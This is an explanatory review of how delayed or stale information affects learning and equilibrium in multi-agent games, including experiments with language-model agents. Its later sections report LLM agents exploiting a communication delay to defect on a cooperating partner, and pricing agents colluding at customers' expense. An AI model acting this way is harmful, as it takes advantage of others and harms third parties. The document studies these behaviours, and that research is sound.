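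If player 2 never invests, a single investment gains player 1 about 0.17 points in the long run. If player 2 always invests, the same investment loses 0.10 points, because the good state would soon have returned anyway. Suppose neither player invests at first, and both learn that investing increases their long-run reward. Once both start investing, it no longer does. A player who sees only the state and its own rewards cannot tell whether the rules or the other player's behavior changed.

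Changing a policy also changes which states the players visit, and so the data everyone learns from. D'Andrea and Light point out that this makes ordinary regret hard to apply. The record of play does not show what another policy would have earned, because the other agents would have learned from different data.

The counterpart of a Nash equilibrium in these games is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain in any state by changing its policy alone. D'Andrea and Light argue that we should not generally expect independent learners to reach one. They prove that for two standard types of learner, the record of play approaches a weaker condition, in which no player would gain on average by committing to one fixed action for the current move after seeing the state. This holds even if the policies never settle. One type, an actor-critic learner, estimates how good its actions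 are while it changes its policy, and the proof requires policies to change slowly enough for these estimates to keep up.

### Seeing the others late

Fu and colleagues' Rainbow Delay Compensation is a method for agents whose view of the game mixes information of different ages. The delays are random, but the agent keeps the newest report it has, so no part of its view can age by more than one step per time step.

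A neural network called the compensator estimates the agent's full current view from its recent views and actions and the age of each part of the view. One version, Flash, corrects everything in a single pass. The other, Echo, moves the view forward one step at a time and doesn't change the parts already current. With a delay of six steps, Echo takes about 0.02 seconds and Flash 0.004, but Flash usually loses more accuracy as delays grow.

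During training, the compensator learns by comparing its estimates with the true views. Its predictions depend on how the other agents behave, which changes as they learn, so Fu and colleagues train it alongside the agents. They also give the true state to the network that evaluates the team's actions during training. A teacher trained with delays of only one to three steps guides the agents' choices.

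The researchers tested the method on six tasks. In Tag, three predators chase a faster prey. In Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding, and in Reference, two agents each know only the other's destination and must communicate. The other three tasks are battles from the video game StarCraft II. Delays ranged from three to nine steps in the first three tasks, whose episodes last 25 steps, and from zero to six steps in the battles. The table gives average rewards for the first three tasks and win rates for the battles. Its last column compares the full method, using Echo, with agents that trained under delay without compensating for it.

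| Task | No delay | Trained without delay, tested with it | Trained with delay | Full method | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 213.4 | 92.3 | 127.0 | 189.2 | 72% |
| Spread | −33.1 | −45.9 | −39.6 | −31.4 | all |
| Reference | −17.6 | −28.3 | −29.9 | −17.0 | all |
| 3 against 5 | 99.7% | 62.2% | 83.4% | 99.8% | all |
| 5 against 6 | 84.8% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 84.5% | nearly all |
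| 6 against 8 | 92.0% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 89.3% | 97% |

Where the full method beats the undelayed agents, Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to extra training.

Reconstructing the view accounts for only part of the recovery. In the two hardest battles, agents without a compensator still won 79% and 69% of the time if the evaluating network saw the true state and the agents started training with true views that were gradually withdrawn. The compensator mattered more at delays of three to nine steps, where agents without it won 7% of the time in the 6-against-8 battle, compared with 45% for the full method. At a fixed delay of eight steps, the full method won just 6% of the time. Fu and colleagues suggest that the compensator fails because it works from one agent's perspective and ignores how the others affect the environment.

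Agents can also become so used to old information that they perform worse with fresh information. In Tag, agents trained with delays but no compensator scored 135 at a fixed delay of three steps and 110 with no delay.

All these results are task scores. The learning agents are teammates with a common goal, the prey in Tag follows a fixed policy, and the game controls the enemy units. A higher score therefore shows better teamwork against a fixed opponent, but it doesn't show whether any agent could gain by changing its policy.

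Late payoffs in Matching Pennies make the equilibrium harder to learn without changing it, but delay during play can change the equilibrium itself. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) varies the time between choosing and carrying out an action in a simple two-player fighting game. Without delay, agents can react to every move, and their strategies become purely reactive. As the delay grows, they increasingly have to guess what the opponent will do, until at long delays play is nearly random. Agents trained at different delays are in effect learning different games, so a change in their behaviour doesn't necessarily mean they failed to reach equilibrium.

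### Learning from old experience

An agent's memory can be out of date even if it sees the present perfectly. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the action earns a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the agent updates the estimate to

$$(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the value of a reward in the next round relative to one now. The estimate is a weighted average of past experience, some of which may date from when the other agents had different policies.

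Earlier methods avoided this by having all agents agree on when to change their policies. Between those times, everyone's policy stayed the same, so each agent could learn as if it were alone. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, remove the common timetable. Each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and repeats the following steps:

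1. It keeps one policy for a phase of thousands of rounds, occasionally trying a random action, and updates its estimates after every round.
2. At the end of the phase, it keeps the policy if its estimates show it to be best or nearly best.
3. Otherwise, it still keeps the policy with probability $\lambda$. This is called inertia.
4. If it does change, it picks at random among the policies that now look best or nearly best.

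Other agents may change their policies in the middle of a phase, so the agent has to discard old evidence quickly. Many Q-learners reduce the learning rate $\eta$ over time to average out random errors. If $\eta$ is one divided by the number of visits to a state and action, every visit counts equally, so after 1,000 visits it takes another 9,000 for the old evidence to fall to a tenth of the total weight. With a constant rate of 0.08, it takes 28 visits. Fully correcting the estimates takes longer, because each update also uses the estimate for the next state, which may be outdated too. The constant rate also leaves some permanent noise in the estimates, so an agent keeps a policy that looks nearly best, even if another looks slightly better.

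Forgetting old information quickly doesn't help if all the agents keep changing their policies. Inertia makes agents sometimes keep their current policies, which gives the others time to correct their estimates. *Asynchronous Decentralized Q-Learning in Stochastic Games*, an earlier version of the work, describes inertia as a random coordination mechanism. It does what random timing did for the two players who kept swapping colours. Because inertia is random, the earlier theorem about fixed rules that may never settle does not apply here.

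### What the Q-learning guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to weakly acyclic games, in which agents starting from any combination of non-random policies can reach a pure equilibrium by switching to best replies one agent at a time. These games include teams with a common reward and potential games with finitely many states, but not Matching Pennies.

Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that, for any probability below 1, the agents' policies will be at an equilibrium with at least that probability in every sufficiently late round. These policies exclude the agents' occasional random actions. The learning rates must be small enough and the phases long enough, and no phase may be longer than a fixed multiple $R$ of the shortest possible one. The agents must also experiment rarely, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents stay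 at one equilibrium forever, and it gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes.

In the proof, policy changes come in bursts, separated by quiet periods long enough for the estimates to become accurate. Away from equilibrium, there is always some chance that inertia keeps every agent's policy fixed except that of the one agent whose change helps. At equilibrium, agents with accurate estimates have no reason to change. If the agents are much more likely to enter equilibrium than to leave it, they spend nearly all their time there.

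The researchers tested the algorithm on a game with two players and two states. The players do best when they choose the same action in the low-cost state and different actions in the high-cost state, because different actions usually return them to the low-cost state. If both players correct a mistake at the same time, they make it again. Phases lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.08 and an inertia of 0.2. The policies were at an equilibrium in 26% of 500 runs at the start, 73% after 20,000 rounds and 98% after 40,000.

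This was much faster than the proof guarantees. With these settings, the proof's lower bound on the chance of reaching equilibrium within two bursts is about seven in a trillion. So the theorem shows that the method can work in principle, but the evidence that it works at practical settings comes from one very small game.

Many agents based on neural networks also store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If a buffer holds the last 5,000 episodes and the agent samples them evenly, the average sample is 2,500 episodes old. Q-learning can use data from the agent's own earlier policy because each update uses the next action that is best by current estimates. But the stored rewards and next states also depend on the other agents' old policies, and Q-learning doesn't correct for changes in those. A larger buffer therefore makes the estimates steadier but bases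 them on older behavior by the other agents.

### When rewards arrive late

When only the reward is delayed, an agent can store the state and action that produced it and update once the reward arrives. A delay of ten rounds should matter little in the Q-learning method above, because agents keep their policies fixed for thousands of rounds, so most late rewards still come from the policies in use. When agents change their policies every round, late rewards come from policies they have already replaced.

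Fu and colleagues cite Delay-Adaptive Multi-Agent V-Learning, an algorithm for this problem that Yuyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 with proofs that it converges under both finite and infinite delays. It builds on V-learning, which, according to D'Andrea and Light, produces correlated or coarse correlated policies in games with several players. These policies are equilibria, but of a weaker kind than Nash.

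### Why an average of the past can help

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. Developers often use old copies on purpose. A delay of one round is enough to drive ordinary optimistic learners away from equilibrium, but developers use many old copies instead of one.

Suppose each player in Matching Pennies plays the best reply to the other's choice in the latest round they know about, which is $m$ rounds out of date. If they start with a constant history, each player shows heads for $2(m+1)$ rounds, then tails for $2(m+1)$ rounds, and repeats this cycle forever. Increasing $m$ lengthens the cycle without reducing its amplitude.

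In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player instead gives the best reply to the other's average play so far. Let $A$ and $B$ be the players' average leans towards heads, from −1 for always tails to 1 for always heads. Each new round changes an average by only about $1/t$ of the distance between it and the latest action. If we treat time as continuous, this gives

$$t\,\frac{dA}{dt} = \operatorname{sign}(B) - A, \qquad t\,\frac{dB}{dt} = -\operatorname{sign}(A) - B .$$

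The sum $|A| + |B|$ is what the two players together could gain by deviating from their average strategies. When we calculate how it changes, the two sign terms cancel, leaving

$$t\,\frac{d}{dt}\big(|A|+|B|\big) = -\big(|A|+|B|\big),$$

so the possible gain shrinks like $1/t$. In separate rounds, the players overshoot slightly whenever one of them switches sides, and the gain shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$.

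The mean age of the data in this average is half the age of the game, so they are usually much older than a single snapshot. They cause less trouble because the average changes more and more slowly, while a snapshot changes as fast as the rival did. Averaging also calmed drivers' reactions while making their information older.

In ordinary Matching Pennies, the snapshot players also show each side half the time, so their averages happen to match the equilibrium. If matching on heads wins three points instead of one, both players show heads one third of the time at equilibrium. The best reply to a single side is the same as before, so the snapshot players still show heads half the time. With fictitious play, their averages approach one third. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play's averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions.

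However, only the time average of play converges. The players keep switching sides, in longer and longer stretches, so a developer who trains against the whole past and then uses only the latest agent may still get one that is easy to exploit.

### How current methods use old copies

Modern versions save copies of the agent during training and draw its opponents from them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes fictitious self-play, which picks every past copy with equal probability. This breaks cycles but wastes games on weak opponents. Prioritised fictitious self-play picks harder opponents more often, for example in proportion to $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the agent's chance of winning. An opponent it beats half the time then appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

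Other methods favour recent copies. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) trains the agent against its latest copy with a set probability, and otherwise against an older copy, each equally likely to be chosen. The opponent stays fixed during each episode. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulation, the agent trained mostly against recent copies, and its progress tended to level off after three million steps. The researchers suspected that it had adapted too closely to the newest copies, so they switched to a broader range of past opponents.

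*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to programs that try to crash each other in a shared computer memory. In each round, a language model helps evolve a new program to compete against all previous winners. Individually, programs evolved for one round beat only about 28% of human-written ones, but later programs became more general. As in fictitious play, each new opponent changes the task less than the one before.

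An agent can also train with an old copy of itself as an anchor instead of an opponent. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) penalises the agent for moving away from a running average of its own past network weights. If play circles quickly around an equilibrium, this average stays near the centre and pulls the agent inward. Unlike a reward for randomness, this pull need not change where the agent settles, because it vanishes once the agent stops moving and the average catches up. This picture is only approximate for neural networks, because averaging their weights is not the same as averaging their strategies.

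Maidment and colleagues tested the method on nine variants of three small games in which they could calculate exactly how much an opponent could gain by exploiting each agent. The method matched or beat methods that reward randomness on the standard games, and did better on the variants with many useless actions. The averaged agent was often harder to exploit than the latest one, as expected from fictitious play.

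### Measured comparisons

Training against many past opponents does not always give the best score. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that, in the card game Big 2, agents trained against their current selves did better on all three tests than agents trained against saved copies, scoring 80.5% against 75.4% on the first. The researchers suggest that using a pool of saved copies makes the training signal less focused, which matters when training is short.

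*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training against a single snapshot of an adversary with training against a pool of them. One agent steers two wind turbines while an adversary falsifies their sensor readings. In the first method, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. In the second, each trained against all earlier adversaries. In the third, the controller and adversary learned at the same time.

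The single-snapshot method showed the expected forgetting. One of its controllers could no longer cope with ordinary sensor noise, and another did badly even without errors. Without an adversary, the pool gave the best results in nearly every round of training. Yet the best controller overall came from the single-snapshot method. In its worst test it produced 8% more power than turbines without steering, while other controllers lost 32% and 39%. But Quick and colleagues chose the strongest controller from each method's sequence, so a method could score well with one good controller even if many others had forgotten what they learned. They also doubt that any of the three methods would converge. The result therefore measures the performance of a selected controller and provides little evidence about equilibrium.

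McDonald and colleagues measured both how often agents beat each other in their fighting game and how easily they could be exploited, with five training runs per method. Agents trained by prioritised fictitious self-play beat those from every other method on average. But new opponents trained to exploit each agent did about as well against the agents trained by prioritised fictitious self-play as against those trained by ordinary self-play, with no statistically significant difference. The running-average method of Maidment and colleagues also beat ordinary self-play head to head, but its agents were the easiest to exploit, unlike in the small games. The methods had received little tuning, and better-trained opponents might find weaknesses that these missed. Even so, an agent that wins more games can be further from equilibrium than the agents it beats.

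## How do two language-model agents behave when they see each other late?

In McDonald and colleagues' fighting game, delay changed which strategies were worth using. It has a similar effect when agents cooperate only because each expects the other to retaliate against cheating. If an agent finds out late that the other has cheated, it also retaliates late, so the cheater benefits for longer.

### How delay makes cheating pay

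The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection.

The game is dominance-solvable, so players who give the best reply to what they last saw will settle on mutual defection however long the delay. Delay matters only to players who consider, or at least provoke, the other player's response to their own moves.

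Suppose both players cooperate until they learn of a defection, and then defect for the rest of the game. With a delay of $m$ rounds, a player who starts defecting earns 5 points per round instead of 3 for $m+1$ rounds, a gain of 2 per round, and then 1 instead of 3 once the punishment begins, a loss of 2 per round. The table shows the result for a player who starts defecting with 30 rounds left.

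| Delay $m$ | Gain before punishment | Loss afterwards | Net result | Defection pays if started in the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 58 | −56 | 1 round |
| 5 | 12 | 48 | −36 | 11 rounds |
| 10 | 22 | 38 | −16 | 21 rounds |
| 20 | 42 | 18 | +24 | 41 rounds |

Better forecasts do not remove this incentive. Weighted optimistic learning helps an agent guess its rival's current action by extrapolating from earlier changes, but a rival about to defect for the first time has not yet made a change to extrapolate from.

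*Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) derives a sufficient condition for cooperation in a game of fixed length. Two players each have an agent at every location in a network. The locations play one round each in random order, and an alarm about a defection takes up to $m$ rounds to reach the other locations. The condition is that defecting must not raise a player's payoff on average over all the rounds in which the player might start. With the payoffs above and 60 rounds, this holds only for delays of up to 16 rounds. Cooperation may still be possible at longer delays, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

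### Patient players can wait

If the game has no fixed end, the answer depends on patience. Let a payoff in the next round be worth $\delta$ times the same payoff now. Cooperating forever is worth 3 per round on average, and defecting is worth $5(1-\delta^{m+1}) + \delta^{m+1}$. Cooperation is therefore at least as good if

$$\delta^{m+1} \ge \tfrac12 .$$

In other words, a payoff $m+1$ rounds away must be worth at least half as much as one now. The smallest $\delta$ that meets this condition is 0.5 without delay, 0.89 with a delay of five rounds and 0.97 with a delay of 20.

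Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014) prove a much more general result in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*. If every observation arrives within $m$ rounds, sufficiently patient players can achieve any equilibrium payoffs that patient players could achieve without the lag. The proof splits the game into $m+1$ threads played in turn, like the copies of a delayed learner. Players respond to a defection only in later rounds of the same thread, even if they learn of it sooner. Each thread is then a repeated game without lags, in which the next round is worth $\delta^{m+1}$ as much as the current one.

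Waiting is useful because lags can be random, and a player may not know what the other has seen. If players wait long enough, they have probably all received the relevant observations before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and colleagues use this to extend their results to lags with no upper limit and to observations that occasionally never arrive. With two players, this works if the observations that do arrive are almost always accurate. In their other version, players can also send each other messages. In both versions, every observation has a timestamp, so a player knows which round it describes.

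*Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) allows a different fixed delay between each pair of players and also finds that patient players can cooperate. But these theorems only show that cooperation is possible. Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium, and the theorems don't determine whether players will reach the better one.

### People with different reaction times

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how reaction time affects people in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Pairs of students played for 60 seconds and then changed partners. In one version, they could switch between cooperation and defection at any time and saw the other's choice almost at once. In another, the minute had eight stages, and players learned the other's choice only at the end of each stage. In a third, they made a single choice for the whole minute.

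Once players had some experience, the median pair cooperated 89% of the time in continuous play, 25% with eight stages and never with a single choice. The payoffs mattered much more when reactions were slow. From the payoffs least favourable to cooperation to the most favourable, the median rose from 81% to 93% in continuous play and from zero to 75% with eight stages.

In theory, cooperation should collapse even in continuous play, because everyone knew when the minute would end. Nobody can punish a defection at the very end, so each player wants to defect slightly before the other, and this reasoning leads back to the start. Friedman and Oprea explain why it loses force when reactions are fast. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 10, a lone defector earns $x$, a lone cooperator earns nothing, and mutual defection pays $y$. If a player needs a fraction $\tau$ of the period to react, planning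 to cooperate to the end costs at most

$$(x + y - 10)\,\tau$$

compared with perfectly timing a defection. The median response to a defection took 0.62 seconds, or about 1% of the period. With $x = 18$ and $y = 4$, the possible loss was therefore about 0.12 points out of roughly 10. With eight stages it was 1.5 points, which makes defecting first more tempting.

From this argument and some further assumptions, the researchers derived a formula for the share of time that the median pair cooperates:

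$$1 - \frac{\sqrt2\,x}{10-y}\,\tau .$$

They then ran new sessions with two to 60 stages per minute. Cooperation fell almost linearly as the stages got longer, close to the formula's predictions. The benefit of fast reactions may be smaller in larger groups. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment*, four people decided how much to contribute to a public good, and continuous play had a weaker effect than in simpler dilemmas.

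### The delayed dilemma with language models

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) ran a similar game with pairs of language-model agents, using either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. Each trial simulated 60 seconds. Each agent chose to cooperate or defect once per second, with the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 used above.

Each choice took effect after a delay, when a server changed the payoffs and informed the other agent. The other agent therefore saw a defection as soon as it took effect, but its response was delayed by the same amount. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) proves that each agent has equivalent information for choosing an action whether actions or observations are delayed. In both cases, the newest observation is $m$ rounds old when the action takes effect.

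Each second, the agents received their current choices and total rewards, along with a timestamped list of changes from the last 15 seconds. They had to describe the opponent's personality, predict the results of cooperating and defecting, and then choose one. Their instructions stated the delay and told them to maximise their own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay. Both agents had the same personality description, which a language model wrote to portray someone highly agreeable, neurotic and not very conscientious.

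The researchers ran ten trials for each delay and measured behaviour in the last 20 seconds of each trial. For both models, mutual cooperation was highest without delay, fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. The share of time in which one agent exploited the other rose at 5 and 10 seconds and fell again at 15 and 20, while mutual defection changed little. With Claude Sonnet 4, the total amount of exploitation was similar at delays of 0 and 20 seconds, but without delay it tended to continue once it had begun, while with a 20-second delay it came in scattered episodes.

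People's behaviour suggests that cooperation would instead fall steadily as the lag grows. For these payoffs, Friedman and Oprea's formula predicts cooperation of about 71% at a reaction lag of 5 seconds, 41% at 10, 12% at 15, and zero from about 17. The formula describes the whole minute rather than just the last third, when people cooperated least, so the recovery at 20 seconds looks even more surprising.

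### Why cooperation recovered

Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. Longer delays make defection more tempting because retaliation comes later, but they also slow down chains of retaliation, in which each agent answers the other's last defection.

Suppose two players copy each other's last known move, with a delay of $m$ rounds. If one defects for a single round, the other copies the defection $m+1$ rounds later, the first copies that after another $m+1$ rounds, and the chain continues forever. Without delay, one player exploits the other every round. With a delay of five rounds, this happens every sixth round, and with a delay of 20, every twenty-first.

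To test the explanation, the researchers simulated simple agents that don't use a language model. With probability $p$, an agent copies its opponent. Otherwise, it defects with probability $\alpha m$, so the temptation to defect grows with the delay $m$. With $p$ at 0.8 or 0.9 and $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2, averages over 500 trials largely reproduced the fall and recovery of cooperation.

However, the model's recovery depends on the short trial. In the long run, copying only passes existing choices back and forth, so each agent's chance of defecting approaches $\alpha m$, capped at 1. Longer delays should then always mean less cooperation. The table gives the calculated chance of mutual cooperation for $p = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, assuming both agents start by cooperating.

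| Delay (seconds) | Last 20 seconds of a 60-second trial | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 47% | 25% |
| 10 | 39% | 0% |
| 15 | 56% | 0% |
| 20 | 66% | 0% |

Defection builds up each time the agents respond to each other, and a one-minute trial with a 20-second delay leaves little time for that. Choices made in the first 20 seconds take effect between seconds 20 and 40, and the first reactions to them between seconds 40 and 60. The researchers therefore measured the agents' first reactions at this delay, but their seventh to tenth at a delay of 5 seconds. Four-minute trials at 20 seconds would allow as many reactions as one-minute trials at 5 seconds, and the model's cooperation rate at the end would then be about 10% instead of 66%. Running the language models for longer would show whether their recovery is also temporary.

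With a 20-second delay, the trial also ends before any response to a defection in the measured period can take effect. An agent that understood this and knew when the trial would end would defect throughout that period. So the recovery is not evidence that long delays make cooperation more worthwhile.

The agents' memory may also matter. At delays of 15 and 20 seconds, the start of a defection has dropped out of the 15-second list, or is about to, when the opponent's response appears. An agent that defected briefly and then returned to cooperation would see the opponent defect for no apparent reason. At 5 and 10 seconds, the list can show both the defection and the response. The recovery begins at the delay where agents start to lose the record of who defected first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this loss from the effect of the delay itself.

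### Exploitation or misunderstanding?

Nishimoto and colleagues conclude that the agents exploited the delay without being told to. As evidence, they quote an agent that, in a trial with a 5-second delay, said of its opponent, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and then defected again.

The agent exploited the lack of retaliation, but attributed that lack to the opponent's character rather than to the delay. This is the same kind of mistake a learner makes when it treats an old report as current. An agent reasoning strategically would have defected because it knew no response could arrive for another few seconds. The two cases call for different remedies, since reminding agents which responses could have arrived by now might prevent the misunderstanding but could make deliberate exploitation easier.

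The agents' instructions stated the delay, so the agents may have reacted to reading about it rather than to experiencing it. Trials with an unannounced delay, or with an announced delay that did not exist, would help separate the two effects. Language models may also struggle to use information about a delay. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that they lack a sense of passing time in negotiations with deadlines.

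The personality description probably also affected the results. The researchers report that the agents often returned to cooperation soon after defecting because they were so agreeable. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which language models, like people, found it hard to restore trust after a betrayal. With less forgiving agents, a single defection could end cooperation for the rest of the trial, and there would be no chain of retaliation for the delay to slow down.

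Ten trials per delay is a small sample for behaviour that varies this much, although chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed the same pattern. The experiment has no known replication. Both agents had the same delay, so the results do not show what happens when one can react faster than the other.

The models' weights never changed, so the agents could adapt only through what they read in each prompt. Their responses to old moves, and the chains of responses that followed, resemble the cycles that delayed learners fall into. But an independent learner in this game would learn to defect with or without a delay. The fall in cooperation at moderate delays fits the theory of repeated games better, because it depends on how soon each agent expects the other to respond.

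### Other experiments with slow agents

Delays of several seconds are realistic for language models. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test based on the video game League of Legends, GPT-6 Astra took 16.7 seconds per request at high reasoning effort and 7.5 at low effort. It completed 16.7% of its tasks at high effort and 25% at low effort.

In other experiments, longer delays simply made results worse. *ROAR* added delays to agents using the model Qwen 3.5 27B in its shooter games. The average score fell from 0.33 to 0.29 with an extra quarter of a second, 0.18 with one second and 0.12 with three. In the level where four agents work as a team, it fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Teammates with a shared score have no reason to exploit each other, so this drop reflects poorer control and coordination. But the delayed agents also acted less often, in only 8% of the game's steps at the longest delay compared with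 74% without added delay. Nishimoto and colleagues avoided this problem by letting agents choose every second at every delay.

An agent is also at a disadvantage when it is slower than its rival. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models play the fighting game Street Fighter. Agents that responded 20% faster consistently beat slower ones. In their trading simulation, faster agents got better prices, but small, fast models often lost this advantage by making bad decisions. These tests measure the value of speed against an opponent and don't show whether two agents can keep cooperating.

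Experiments with automated pricing come closer to the incentive problem, because sellers who keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense, and each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), simulated sellers using Q-learning colluded more when they could detect and react to a rival's current price. The results also suggest that less predictable update times can reduce collusion.

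Patience affects the prices that language models set in a similar market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a patient agent was paired with one instructed to care only about immediate profit, and the patient agent settled on a price of $1.65, below the collusive price of $1.80. The condition $\delta^{m+1} \ge \tfrac12$ implies that a longer delay should work like less patience, but this experiment varied only patience.

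Agents may need something other than the threat of retaliation to sustain desirable cooperation. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of language-model agents in social dilemmas, compared repeated play, reputations, mediators and contracts as ways to sustain cooperation. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models. A contract that attaches payments to the outcome of each round can make defection unprofitable even if the other player learns of it many rounds later, as long as the payment is eventually enforced.

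## Do groups of language-model agents oscillate on last round's information?

Some groups of language-model agents oscillate, others crowd onto one option and stay there, and a few settle at an equilibrium. The outcome depends on the model, the wording of the information and how the prompt presents the past. Most of these experiments give agents the results of the round just played, which is a delay of $m = 0$, so they don't show what happens as information gets older. Nishimoto and colleagues did vary the delay, but with only two agents.

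### Delay and step size without training

Like the agents in the delayed Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents adapt only through what they read in their prompts, so the delay is the age of the newest information in the prompt. The closest equivalent to a step size is how strongly the group's choices shift in response to a report. Because it isn't set explicitly, experimenters have to measure it from behaviour.

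Suppose a group divides between two identical roads, and let $y^t$ be the first road's share of the traffic minus one half. If agents choose afresh every round and react in proportion to the imbalance in the newest report, then

$$y^{t+1} = -k\,y^{t-m}.$$

The imbalance dies out if $k$ is below 1, but if $k$ is above 1 it grows until nearly everyone is on the same road. In this case a longer delay makes each swing last longer but does not change the threshold.

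If agents instead start from their current choices and adjust them, the imbalance follows

$$y^{t+1} = y^t - c\,y^{t-m}.$$

This is the equation for the Cournot firms with late profits, where the largest safe $c$ falls from 2 without delay to 0.149 with a delay of ten rounds. Delay is therefore much more destabilizing for agents that keep their current choice by default. A language model could behave either way, so we cannot predict from a test with fresh reports how the same group would handle old ones.

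### A road game with four broadcasts

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents based on GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. If $n$ of the $N$ agents take a road, the trip takes $20 + 80n/N$ minutes. At the Nash equilibrium the agents split evenly and every trip takes 60 minutes. If a share $p$ takes one of the roads, the average trip takes

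$$60 + 160\,\big(p - \tfrac12\big)^2$$

minutes, so uneven splits are costly even if the roads take turns being crowded.

Each prompt contained the rules, the roads the agent had taken and its travel times over the last five days, and one of four broadcasts. It also included an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The researchers ran each version ten times. In the table, the second column shows the average across runs and the others show the median run.

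| Broadcast | Agents choosing the road that was less crowded the day before | Busier road's share of traffic | Agents changing roads each day | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% | 99% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 73% | 66% | 71 min |
| Tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 63% | 71% | 64 min |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 4% | 97% | 7% | 95 min |

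The agents oscillated most strongly when nothing was broadcast to them. In one run, a random split of 21 to 29 became 29 to 21 in the second round. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched, while only two moved the other way, leaving 48 on the other road. From then on, nearly everyone changed roads every morning. The agents had no shared report, but those on the crowded road all experienced the same slow trip and drew the same conclusion from it.

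With yesterday's travel times, the swings were smaller but did not stop. In similar groups of 20, agents changed roads 77% of the time after a slow trip and 46% of the time after a fast one. If agents switched with these probabilities in every round, traffic would end up alternating between 70–30 and 30–70 splits. The actual swings in these groups varied in size but were close to this on average, with 72% of agents choosing the road that had been less crowded the round before.

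### The same report can calm or destabilise a group

Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with simple learners that keep an estimate of each road's travel time and usually pick the road with the lower estimate. After a trip, a learner updates its estimate for the road it used, moving it 30% of the way towards the actual time. If there is a report, the learner then moves both estimates halfway towards the reported times.

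Adding the report lengthened these learners' average trip from 61 to 91 minutes but shortened the language models' from 96 to 71. The learners' update rule explains why they did worse. Near an even split, a one-minute difference between the two estimates shifts about 2.5% of the traffic, which changes the difference in travel times by four minutes. Without reports, each round multiplies the average difference between the estimates by about 0.25, so it soon disappears. With reports, the learners' steps are too large, even though the reports are as fresh as possible. Each round multiplies the difference by about −1.9, so it changes sign and nearly doubles.

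The same calculation predicts that learners without reports would still settle if they found out their own travel times two rounds late, but would oscillate if the delay were three rounds. A similar test with language models would keep the wording of the broadcast fixed and change only the age of the information in it. Ezaki and colleagues varied the length of the agents' history but always included the previous day.

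### A warning that keeps a crowd in place

With the warning, the agents avoided the nearly empty road because they expected others to rush there, but nobody did. This is not an equilibrium, because at a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road takes 95 minutes and could cut its trip to 26 minutes by switching alone. The researchers continued all ten runs to round 100, and none of the groups stopped avoiding the emptier road.

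The warned agents saw the same prediction fail day after day and kept acting on it. In one run, 89% of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding onto one. The learning rules in the theory do not get stuck like this. An optimistic learner also makes forecasts, but it revises them as new payoffs arrive.

The agents' behaviour depended more on the current message than on the established pattern. When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times in round 31, 96–100% of the agents took the road that had been nearly empty. This moved the jam to that road, but the swings then shrank, and within a few rounds trips took about as long as in groups that had received travel times from the start.

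Agents who receive the warning tend to avoid the emptier road, while those who receive travel times tend to choose it, so a mixture can balance the traffic. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when everyone received travel times, 95 when everyone received the warning, and 65 when five agents received the warning and the rest received travel times. In some conditions, Krall and colleagues' simulated drivers also did better when only some of them had the report.

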